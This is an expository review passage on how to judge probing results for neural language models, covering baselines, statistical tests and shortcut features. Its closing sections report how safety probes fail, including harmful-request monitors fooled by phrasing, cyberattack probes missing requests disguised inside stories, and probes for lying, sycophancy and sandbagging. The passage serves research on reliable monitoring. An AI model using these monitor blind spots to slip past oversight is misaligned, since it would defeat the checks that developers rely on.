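FastText had higher evidence than BERT for tense and for every word-level task in Turkish. Immer and colleagues suggest that building vectors from parts of words helps fastText in Turkish, because Turkish words contain long chains of meaningful endings. BERT did better on dependency labels in every language, and on grammatical case in the other languages where they tested case. An MLP was usually the best probe for pretrained representations on word-level and dependency tasks. Linear probes could also overfit,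 and their evidence fell when weight decay was too weak. When each weight of a linear probe had its own penalty, training drove many of the weights to zero.

They also report that random representations never beat pretrained ones, and present this as solving the puzzle of why untrained networks do well in probing. But their random representation is a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, so it contains no information about the word or its context. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks preserved much information about both. Ordinary accuracy on new data would also have shown that the random vectors are uninformative, since a probe using them can at best guess the most common label. The comparison therefore doesn't show that evidence would distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

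The evidence still addresses the problem of perfect probes, because it depends not only on whether a good probe exists but also on how much of the prior's probability lies near one. But this works only if P stays limited. In the example with eight words, we could add a specification that contains only the correct rule. Its evidence would be 1 with any representation that identifies the words, however poorly it groups them. If the researcher could choose from every conceivable specification after seeing the labels, all such representations would get a perfect score, and the original problem would recur in the choice of specification.

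The amount of data also matters. As the number of labels grows with the probe family held fixed, the complexity penalty per label becomes negligible, and under standard conditions the average log evidence depends only on the family's best predictions. A flexible enough family would then give every lossless representation the same average.

### Copying a part of the model

Researchers chose the family of probes in the methods discussed so far. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose basing it on the model instead, by giving the probe the same form as the component that would have to extract the information. If that component is a linear output layer, the probe is linear.

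They applied the idea to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that let the vector for one word draw on the vectors for others. A head gives each pair of words a weight

wᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (K hᵢ) · (Q hⱼ)

where K and Q are learned matrices and the dot is the usual product of two vectors. The probe uses the same formula and the same size as a head in BERT, but with new matrices that the researchers train to predict syntax trees. To get the probability of a tree, they multiply the weights on all its links and divide by the sum of that product over all possible trees.

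The probe extracted the following amounts from English sentences when applied to the most informative layer of each model. The researchers estimated the total with a larger probe.

| Model | Usable information | Estimated total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 28.0 bits | 31.2 bits | 90% |
| ALBERT | 27.7 bits | 31.2 bits | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 25.5 bits | 31.2 bits | 82% |

The same probe couldn't recover most of the tree from an untrained network with BERT's architecture. When Pimentel and colleagues forced K and Q to be equal, to imitate a popular earlier probe, the best result in English dropped to 23 bits. That restriction makes the probe simpler, but the model's own heads don't have it, so the earlier design underestimated what a head could extract.

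They then removed the trained probe and used the weights that BERT's own heads compute, none of which strongly resembled syntax trees. The 28 bits therefore show only what a head with the right weights could extract, although several of BERT's heads might together extract the same information.

The match between the probe and the head is also incomplete. A head computes the weights, but the probe's last step compares all possible trees, which a head doesn't do. The result concerns only one head, while several heads and later layers could extract more together.

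A natural extension would be to use the whole of BERT as the family, on the grounds that the model can use anything that its full architecture can extract. Pimentel and colleagues explain why this wouldn't work by splitting a probe's loss on test data into four parts:

test loss = H(Z | h) + limits of the family + shortfall in training + sampling error

Usable information is meant to include the limits of the probe family. Training adds a separate shortfall when the trained probe is worse than the best one in the family. With a family as large as BERT, the limits would be small and the shortfall large, so the result would mostly measure how well training went. A single head is small enough for training to come closer to its best setting.

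### Who chooses the family, and why?

A review in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes usable information and conditional probing as ways to specify the reader of a representation. Researchers still have to choose that reader, and the four proposals justify the choice differently.

| Measure | What the researcher chooses | Main justification |
|---|---|---|
| Usable information | The family of probes | A hypothesis about how the network encodes the property |
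| Bayesian mutual information | The family, the prior and the range of dataset sizes | A learner should start without knowledge of the task |
| Model evidence | The set of probe specifications | The set includes the usual probes, and the labels select among them |
| Architectural bottleneck | The component to copy | A component can extract only what its form allows |

Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a correct family. They say the reasons for choosing one must come from outside the theory, and they treat the choice as a hypothesis about the form of the encoding. For example, a 2019 proposal held that distances in a syntax tree match squared distances between word vectors after a linear transformation. Restricting the family to such functions tests that claim directly. If the probes fail, the researcher has evidence against this form of encoding but not against the presence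 of syntax. Similarly, the failure of linear probes for black and white discs did not show that Othello-GPT had no representation of the board.

The Bayesian proposals don't remove the choice, although they appear to leave more to the data. Pimentel and Cotterell report whole curves because the ranking of two representations can change with the number of examples. Immer and colleagues use the labels to select among linear probes and MLPs for each representation, which is fairer than using the same probe for all of them. But they start with those probes mainly because other researchers use them.

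The architectural argument is the best of these justifications if the question is what a model could do with its own representations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires both that a state carry information about a property and that the model be able to exploit it, and treats probing as a simple test of both. An MLP probe's success shows only that an MLP could exploit the information. It becomes evidence about the model when there is reason to think that a later component can do the same calculation. There is some reason to think so for linear probes, since attention heads and MLP layers both begin with linear operations, but the two differ after that first step.

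For other questions, the model's architecture is irrelevant. If a researcher wants to build a monitor that reads a model's activations, the relevant probe family is the one the monitor will use. If she wants to know what a layer adds to a simpler explanation, the baseline matters as much as the probe family. Garg therefore chooses which facts the baseline may use to suit the scientific question, instead of always using an earlier layer, and adds a ceiling based on how well the full input predicts the property.

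Some recent work on language models limits its claims to the probes it used. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) probes for features of optimisation problems with a linear regression, a small MLP and a boosted non-linear method, and describes positive results as showing that a feature is decodable "under the chosen probe family". *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) values usable information because it puts many comparisons on a common scale of bits. However, those bits are comparable only within the same probe family. The figures of 23 and 28 bits for syntax trees, for example, came from the same sentences and differed only because the probes were different.

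*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026), a study of how reasoning develops in language models, justifies its probe by counting how many bits the probe's weights can store. Suppose each of N labels is as unpredictable as a coin toss and the model's weights contain no information about them. If a probe can store only C bits, its possible advantage over guessing shrinks with the square root of C/N, so it can't do much better than guessing when N is far larger than C. The paper concludes that high training accuracy on a large dataset must reflect information in the model.

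This is a good argument against memorisation, but it doesn't show that the model has computed the property. The rule that u and v must be equal takes only a few bits to store, and a small MLP can apply it to a million words, even though the labels look random without u and v. The representation only has to preserve the two numbers, which an untrained network can do.

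## How large a difference from a baseline counts as a finding?

None of the measures so far comes with a threshold. The MLP had a selectivity of 4.5 points on ELMo's first layer, and BERT had an estimated gain of 0.16 bits on English parts of speech, but we can't tell from either number alone whether chance could have produced it. To find out, a researcher needs a null hypothesis, an exact statement of what would be true if there were nothing to find. She then works out how often she would get a score at least as high as hers if the null hypothesis were true. This frequency is the p-value, and many researchers reject the null hypothesis when it is below 0.05.

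### Three ways to have found nothing

Each random baseline comes with its own null hypothesis.

| What the researcher randomises | Null hypothesis | What could still explain a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| The label of each example | The labels are unrelated to the representations | Anything in the input that predicts the label, including word identity |
| The label of each word type | The real labels are no easier to learn than arbitrary labels for each word | Input vectors that already group similar words |
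| The weights of the network | The trained network scores no better than a random one | A shortcut that is easier to read after training |

Labels shuffled one by one are the easiest baseline to beat. A one-hot vector only identifies the word, but a probe trained on one-hot vectors can still learn that "dog" is a noun, so it will do much better on real tags than on shuffled ones.

When the baseline is a control task that gives each word type a random label, whether a difference counts as a finding can depend on whether the probe is scored by accuracy or codelength. On ELMo's layer 0, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, although the real tags took fewer bits to encode. A test based on accuracy would therefore find nothing in that layer, but one based on codelength might. Either test would need many random labellings, because a single control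 task doesn't show how much the control score varies.

### A permutation test, step by step

The numbers in this example are invented. A probe for past and present tense gets 60 of 100 test sentences right, where guessing would get about 50. The researcher shuffles the tense labels among the sentences, trains a new probe of the same kind on them and records its test score. She does this 99 times, and two of the 99 scores are 60 or higher. The p-value is

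p = (1 + random scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + all random scores) = 3/100 = 0.03

The ranking includes the real score because, under the null hypothesis, the real labels are just one more shuffle. The real score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 3% chance of being in the top three.

Next, she keeps the real labels and trains a probe on each of 99 copies of the network with new random weights. If 24 of these probes score 60 or higher, p = 25/100 = 0.25. The trained network's vectors probably contain information about tense, but she has no good evidence that training put it there.

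The two baselines can give different results in real studies too. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) measures how similarly different networks arrange the same words. The researchers shuffled words only with others of the same length, so that word length couldn't explain a match. The real match was closer than all 1,000 shuffled ones in every comparison, including those that involved an untrained network.

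A version of the test that needs less compute shuffles only the test labels and doesn't retrain the classifier. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) uses it on a classifier that tries to identify, from brain signals, which digit a person is saying silently. The researchers shuffled the 1,000 test labels 100,000 times. The median shuffled score was 10.0% and the 99th percentile was 12.2%, while the real score was 22.6%, higher than every shuffled score. Because this version uses only one trained classifier, it doesn't show how much the score would vary if the researchers trained another.

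Both versions assume that the labels are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. If a dataset contains ten paraphrases of each sentence, all with the same label, the researcher has to shuffle the labels by group, so that all ten paraphrases still share one label. Shuffling the labels one by one would treat the paraphrases as independent evidence and could make the p-value far too small.

### The dead salmon

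In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on a BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some features of its activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe scored above chance. The researchers deliberately left the correlations uncorrected and expect that a standard correction would remove them. They consider results like the probe's harder to deal with, because a score can be well above chance but no higher than a random network's. They also cite earlier work in which saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits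 gave plausible results on random networks.

They address this with the test described above, which compares BERT with 100 random copies of the network. No layer of BERT passed for sentiment, and only the middle layers passed for parts of speech. The sentiment result may be a false negative, because 900 training sentences is very little data for a linear probe that takes 768 numbers per sentence, and because BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

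In a third experiment, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. The random copies had random layers but kept the model's trained word vectors, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained model's final layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, yet the paper describes the improvement as slight. When random copies score almost the same, their standard deviation is tiny, so even a small improvement can equal many standard deviations. Researchers therefore need to report the size of a difference as well as the number of standard deviations, which shows only how surprising it is.

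These tests compare networks on a fixed set of sentences, so they don't show whether the trained network would keep its lead on other text. Judging that requires a separate estimate of sampling error.

The random network also has to suit the probe. The paper lists random rotations of the representations as a possible baseline, but an ordinary linear probe can undo a rotation by rotating its own weights. It should therefore get the same score on the rotated and original representations, so a comparison with this baseline could never produce a finding.

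### Explanations as estimates

More broadly, the paper proposes treating any explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. A researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation she will consider and how she will measure errors. For a linear probe, the question is which label belongs to each input, the candidates are linear functions and the error is the classification loss. The researcher then reports the best candidate's remaining error, the uncertainty of the estimate and the null hypotheses she has tested.

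A researcher should also check whether the evidence favours a single explanation. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing, because the other is enough. "The output depends only on A" and "the output depends only on B" fit these observations equally well, however many inputs she tries, so a low p-value can't settle the choice between them. To see that both units matter, she has to run a different test, such as setting one of them to 1 while the input is 0.

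One objection is that the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. The paper replies that many of the better methods, including restricted probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work, which is reasonable as long as researchers test the resulting ideas on new data.

### How many examples does a comparison need?

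The chance that a test detects a real difference is its power, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimated how much data it takes to tell two probing results apart. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the test examples that exactly one of the two probes gets right. If the first probe alone is right on a examples and the second alone on b, then

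χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level. Suppose, for example, that a is 38 and b is 22 in a test of 1,000 sentences. Then χ² is 4.27, and the difference of 1.6 percentage points is significant. With 500 sentences and the same proportions, χ² is 2.13 and the same difference is not significant.

To estimate power, they repeatedly drew samples from the test data and counted how often the difference was significant. Test sets mostly grew in steps of four, and training sets were about four times as large as the test sets. For GloVe in the table, they averaged fixed word vectors over each sentence.

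| Comparison | Task | Test examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and a copy damaged by training on scrambled text | Detecting swapped words | 256 |
| GloVe with and without noise of variance 0.1 | Tense | 1,024 |
| Linear probe and small MLP on BERT | Sentence length | 3,072 |
| BERT and GloVe | Tense | 4,096 |
| GloVe with and without noise of variance 0.03 | Tense | Up to 16,384 |
| Linear probe and small MLP on BERT | Detecting swapped words | More than 16,384 |

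For the last comparison, they conclude that there is no difference and that more data wouldn't reveal one. But the evidence shows only that any difference is too small to detect reliably with 16,384 examples.

They also give a formula for planning a study after a small pilot:

training examples = 8 ln(2F / δ) / (difference in accuracy)²

where F is the number of functions the probe can express and δ, set to 10⁻⁸, is the accepted risk of error. With their value of F for a linear probe on BERT, the numerator is about 384. A difference of 13 percentage points then calls for some 22,000 training examples, and half that difference for four times as many.

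The formula is less reliable than the simulations. Zhu and colleagues set F to 2³² times the number of weights, but if each weight can take 2³² values, F should be 2³² raised to the power of the number of weights. That correction would make the recommended sample sizes more than 350 times larger. Even without it, the formula gave sample sizes from 158,000 to 4.6 million for comparing BERT with GloVe, depending on the pilot, while about 16,000 examples were enough in the simulations.

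Estimating selectivity takes more data than estimating accuracy because the control score adds its own error. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the error doubles, so the same guarantee requires four times as many examples.

Power matters most when a probe finds nothing. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* considers texts of which only a share α mention a demographic group. It derives the smallest share that a probe can reliably detect with n texts:

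α ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

Here s is the distance between the two groups' representations, in standard deviations, and z₁ + z₂ is about 2.49 for a significance level of 0.05 and a power of 0.8. If s is 1, a researcher with 300 texts can detect the difference only if at least 29% of the texts mention a group. With 1,200 texts, 15% is enough. If the share is below the minimum for the sample size, the paper recommends calling a null result "underpowered", not "unbiased".

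### Testing every layer

If none of BERT's 12 layers differs from the baseline and the tests are independent, a researcher who tests each layer at the 0.05 level has a 46% probability (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one chance finding. If she also tries five properties and four probe settings, she runs 240 tests and should expect 12 chance findings.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's method uses that cut-off for the smallest p-value and a slightly looser one for each of the next, and stops at the first failure. Both keep the probability of even one chance finding at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method aims to keep the expected share of chance findings among the accepted results at or below 5%. It looks for the last p-value in the ranking that meets its cut-off and accepts everything up to that point. These five p-values are invented:

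| p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

One result passes the Bonferroni correction, two pass Holm and four pass Benjamini–Hochberg. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which isn't a probing study, 77 of 166 tests passed Benjamini–Hochberg. The paper notes that the method doesn't identify which of the 77 are chance findings.

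Permutation tests need more random networks when the results are corrected for multiple tests. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, but the Bonferroni cut-off for 12 layers is 0.0042. No layer in the experiments on BERT could have passed it, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't report a correction across layers. The paper points out that 20 random networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, but this is true only for a single test, and 12 tests with Bonferroni would need at least 239. With Benjamini–Hochberg, 100 would be enough for the middle layers to pass if at least three of them beat every random network. A researcher could also run just one test, comparing the trained network's best layer score with the best layer score from each random network.

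A correction covers only the tests the researcher counts. If she tries 40 probe settings and reports the best, correcting for 12 layers isn't enough. She can avoid the problem by choosing the layer and settings on development data and then running a single test on new data.

### What recent studies report

Some recent probing studies include these checks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trained each kind of probe with 100 random seeds and simulated picking the best of 100 by validation score. The best new designs beat the linear probes in every simulation, but they beat each other only about half the time, and the paper reports no significant difference between them. With only one seed per design, one of them would probably have looked best.

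*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) shuffles the labels 200 times and reports the smallest p-value this allows, 1/201, for each of its five representations. These results remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for five tests. But a comparison with shuffled labels doesn't show that training produced the structure.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares repeated runs of each probe with runs on shuffled labels. A probe succeeds only if it is significantly better than the shuffled-label runs after a Holm–Bonferroni correction and its average accuracy is at least 5% higher. The second condition matters because the runs reuse the same data, so if the real probe happens to do slightly better on that dataset, adding runs can make even this small difference significant. The 5% margin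 is arbitrary, but it sets an explicit minimum for the size of a finding.

Other parts of interpretability research face the same problem on a larger scale. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, suggests that statisticians develop corrections for studies that screen thousands of neurons. Even a test that rejects every null example may not support the intended claim. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many separate features. The researchers matched features to concepts by how often they were active together, and this test rejected all 16 fake features. When they removed accepted features from the model one at a time, only 45% of the removals specifically damaged the model's predictions for the matching concept, compared with 0.5% for control features that were about equally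 active.

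## Do the remedies detect shortcuts in the probing data?

A probing result can pass a significance test and still come from a shortcut in the data. Control tasks, restricted probes and codelength all guard against a probe that learns too much of the task itself. A shortcut that is easy to read from the representation leaves the probe very little to learn, so a probe that uses one tends to do well on all three.

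### When the format gives the label away

In this invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents how difficult a question is. She collects 500 hard questions from an exam and 500 easy ones from a quiz. All the exam questions have lettered options, and none of the quiz questions do. One of the numbers in the representation h is +1 for questions with lettered options and −1 for the rest, and nothing in h depends on difficulty itself. A linear probe then needs only one weight to get every label right.

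| Measure | Result | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new questions from the same sources | 100% | 100% |
| Selectivity, with a random label for each question | 50 points | 50 points |
| Online codelength for 1,000 labels | 24 bits | 10 bits |
| Usable information for linear probes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Permutation test with 99 shuffles | p = 0.01 | p = 0.01 |

The probe gets about half of the control labels right, because the random labels it memorised don't help with new questions. To measure the codelength, Alice sends the first ten labels with the uniform code, which takes 10 bits. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 99%, the other 990 labels take 14 bits, for a total of 24 bits, compared with 1,000 for the uniform code. Restricting the probe wouldn't help detect the shortcut, since this probe is already about as simple as a probe can be. A comparison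 with an untrained network would raise doubts only if the format were about as easy to read from the untrained vectors.

Any score that depends only on the representations and the labels has the same problem. Let zᵢ be the difficulty of question i and fᵢ its format, both written as +1 or −1. In the researcher's data zᵢ = fᵢ for every question, so the pairs (hᵢ, zᵢ) are identical to the pairs (hᵢ, fᵢ), and such a score must be the same for difficulty as for format. Collecting more questions from the same two sources wouldn't change this.

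### Breaking the link

If the researcher suspects the format, she can use conditional probing with the format as the baseline. In her data the format leaves no uncertainty about the label, so the result is 0 bits whether or not the model represents difficulty. Conditioning prevents the false finding here, but it can't reveal a real one unless the format sometimes fails to predict the label. If one question in ten had the other format, the format would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty for h to reduce.

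She can also collect balanced data, in which half of the hard questions and half of the easy ones have lettered options. Or she can test her probe only on questions that break the original pattern, such as hard questions without options.

| Test data | A probe that reads the format | A probe that reads difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced | 50% | 100% |
| Pattern reversed | 0% | 100% |

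If the original probe fails on the new data, the researcher knows that it relied on the format. To find out whether h also encodes difficulty, she has to train a new probe on balanced data, because the original data didn't favor difficulty over format. Devbunova took both steps with the probe that misclassified rewritten user messages as tests, and retraining removed most of the errors.

Two other results from the same study show how hard it is to build such data. Rewriting the messages to control one feature introduced another, because the rewriting model filled in answers in some of them. The original probe labelled only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests with these answers in place, compared with 94 to 95% after Devbunova removed the answers. Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests made for testing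 models. Neither probe labelled any of these prompts as a test. This is a reason to doubt that the retrained probe had learned a general concept of testing, although a bare harmful request may contain nothing that marks it as a test.

### Neighbouring words and familiar meanings

Shortcuts to grammar are harder to remove because grammar and vocabulary are correlated in ordinary text. The word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective, so a probe that can identify the neighbouring words can often guess a word's part-of-speech tag. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) use the term "context-only hypothesis" for the idea that the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words.

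To see whether the hypothesis was plausible, they trained small MLPs to predict a nearby word, out of a vocabulary of 8,282, from a single vector. The table gives the accuracies as percentages.

| Word to name | ELMo, layer 0 | ELMo, layer 1 | BERT, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous word | 11.3 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| Next word | 12.1 | 43.7 | 62.3 |
| Two words away | 7.6 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Three words away | 5.6 | 12.8 | 14.7 |

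A probe can identify the next word from BERT's vectors more than half the time. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that BERT may do better than ELMo in studies of syntax because it records the surrounding words more exactly. They offer a similar explanation for why part-of-speech probes do best on early layers and parsing probes on middle ones. A word's immediate neighbours are easiest to read from layers 2 and 3, and more distant words from layers 5 and 6.

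They then argue that the usual remedies can't reject the hypothesis. Control tasks test only whether the probe can memorise. Context-free word vectors contain no information about neighbouring words, so outperforming them is not evidence of syntax. An untrained network does include that information, but a trained one may preserve it in a form the probe can use more easily. This last argument is weaker than the others. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks were better than the trained ones at identifying neighbouring words but still worse at tagging, which is hard to explain if the neighbours' identities are all that matters.

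Restricting the probe didn't resolve the question either. If BERT's layer 6 encoded syntax accessibly, its lead over plain word vectors should have been largest when the probe had little training data. Instead, the word vectors did better with up to 1,024 training examples at naming the grammatical relation between two words, and with up to 512 at deciding whether two words were linked. An informal look at the results suggested that probes on word vectors learn easy relations faster, such as the one between "the" and its noun.

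Kunz and Kuhlmann also joined each of ELMo's word vectors to a copy of itself, which adds no information. The doubled vectors beat ELMo's layer 1 with up to 2,048 examples, which the original vectors never did. With all the data, doubling made almost no difference (72.7% and 72.9%, compared with 85.7% for layer 1). Measures of how quickly a probe learns, including the online codelength, can therefore favour a representation merely because its vectors are longer.

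Like Zhang and Bowman's version, the neighbour experiment doesn't show that a syntax probe uses the information. The hypothesis is also very hard to reject, since a strong enough probe could work out most of the grammar from the words. Conditional probing with the neighbours' word vectors as the baseline would be a more practical test. It would show whether, say, a linear probe can extract anything from the representation that it can't extract from the neighbouring words.

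Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested whether probes use a related shortcut, the meaning of the words. A probe that has learned that "eat" and "apple" tend to go together can link them without using grammar. The researchers trained probes on normal English and tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The invented words had regular English endings, so the correct syntax tree stayed the same.

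One probe had to find the links between words in the tree. On the invented words, the share it found fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With BERT, it was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that used only context-free word vectors and positions. The other probe predicted how many steps apart two words are in the tree, and its score was the correlation with the true distances. Its baseline ignored the words and always gave the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking every word to the next one.

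Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, but make no claim about what the models encode. The probes may be at fault, and a fair test would also train them on invented words, but there were too few of them. The invented words were presumably absent from the models' training data too, so their vectors may have been worse, which would hurt even a probe that used only grammar. BERT's remaining lead is good evidence that meaning isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out the context-only hypothesis, because "the", "of" and the word endings could still help.

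### Kinds of reasoning or kinds of dataset?

Recent work on reasoning closely parallels the invented case of the exam and the quiz. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets. They labelled one dataset deductive, one inductive and one abductive (finding the best explanation). At layer 32, a linear probe predicted these labels with 100% accuracy. A permutation test with 5,000 shuffles gave p < 0.0002.

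Since each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, the probe could have been recognising the datasets. To remove this information, Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression to predict each vector from its dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

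The fall to chance is real, but the method all but guarantees it. Predicting a vector from its dataset amounts to predicting the dataset's average vector. Leaving the other two features aside, the subtraction gives

rᵢ = hᵢ − average h for the dataset of question i

so all three groups now have an average of zero. For a logistic regression on groups of equal size with the same average, the loss is lowest when every weight is zero, and the probe can only guess. Adding the other two features doesn't change this, and ridge regression weakens it only slightly. The same would happen if Qwen3-14B had a perfect representation of deduction, because in these data deduction and the first dataset are the same label. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and leave a version without the dataset labels to future work.

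Their narrower control doesn't support the conclusion. When they kept only the two datasets with four answer options, the probe was still almost perfect, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. But the remaining difference could be vocabulary, subject matter or reasoning. (They also report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier given only the number of options. It should have reached 66.7%, because only the third dataset has two options.) The model's written reasoning resembled a description of the intended kind in only 42.5% of cases. That casts some doubt on whether there are three distinct strategies, though the figure depends on how the descriptions are worded.

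The study therefore shows that, in this design, 100% accuracy is no evidence that a model represents different kinds of reasoning separately, but it doesn't rule out such representations. Testing for them would require different kinds of reasoning within one dataset and format, which Sahoo and colleagues also recommend.

### Harmful requests and lies

Shortcuts matter in practice when developers use probes to monitor language models. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. For the model Gemma-3-4b-it, a probe trained on one dataset of each kind was 99.6% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. On HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, it recognised 29.5%. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this drop, since the probe also flagged 15.4% of the harmless requests in another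 dataset.

A naive Bayes classifier that uses only counts of words and short phrases was 84 to 100% accurate on the original kind of test, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets. High accuracy there is therefore no evidence that a probe has found a representation of harm. The classifier's accuracy doesn't prove that the probe uses the same words, so Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the requests but keep their structure, as in "How to make a bread" for "How to make a bomb", and then paraphrase these harmless versions. The table shows the probes' accuracy on requests from AdvBench.

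| Model | Harmful original | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified about three-quarters of the harmless requests as harmful until the phrasing changed. They also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. An MLP failed on the unparaphrased versions much as the linear probes did, so capacity was not the problem. When Wang and colleagues asked the three models whether a request was harmful, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset tested. The models could therefore distinguish harmful from harmless requests, although answering a question allows more computation than goes into the single vector the probe takes as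 input.

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the failure doesn't identify the shortcut, because datasets differ in several ways at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated some of these differences for probes that detect factual errors in medical answers. They rewrote 500 exam questions in four styles, labelled them by medical specialty and added questions from two other collections. The direction that separates true from false was largely stable within medicine but failed in some transfers between collections, and question format didn't explain these failures.

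A more targeted approach reverses one suspected correlation at a time. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used it to test eight linear probes from earlier work on truth and deception. In ordinary data, true answers are usually also more probable than false ones, match the speaker's beliefs and follow instructions. Each of the paper's three test sets reverses one of these correlations. In the compliance test, for example, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

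Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on both simple facts and answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed all three. The earlier probes were also linear, so the improvement probably comes from the training data. But the tests cover only three suspected shortcuts, and the new training data directly target one of them.

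Probes sometimes use a shortcut, relying on text that reveals the behaviour they are meant to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) examines probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Removing text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. A monitor that depends on such text may detect little that someone reading the transcript would miss.

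### What architecture and varied data can fix

A probe can also fail on new data without having learned a shortcut. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a text of 900,000 tokens therefore affects the average 9,000 times less than it would on its own, however well the probe recognises it. To address this, one of the new designs computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

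The next table shows, for each of four probes, the percentage of attacks it missed and the percentage of harmless requests it flagged. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that another model has placed inside a story.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 99.13 | 47.56 | 0.5 | 11.41 |
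| Attention | 87.88 | 43.39 | 0.0 | 10.07 |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 1.34 | 35.50 | 1.17 | 7.04 |
| Attention with windows | 3.03 | 42.46 | 1.23 | 6.71 |

A better architecture nearly solved the problem of long texts, even when trained only on short ones. More varied training data, which included long texts, also nearly solved it but required 22 times the resources. All four probes were also trained on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach happened. Like balanced data, these questions make security vocabulary a less reliable shortcut.

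This is evidence that probes for harmful requests can learn more than surface patterns, but the window design still misses 42% of the disguised attacks. Its developers also need only a reliable detector, so a feature that merely accompanies attacks in real traffic would work well for them, but it would not support a claim about what Gemini represents.

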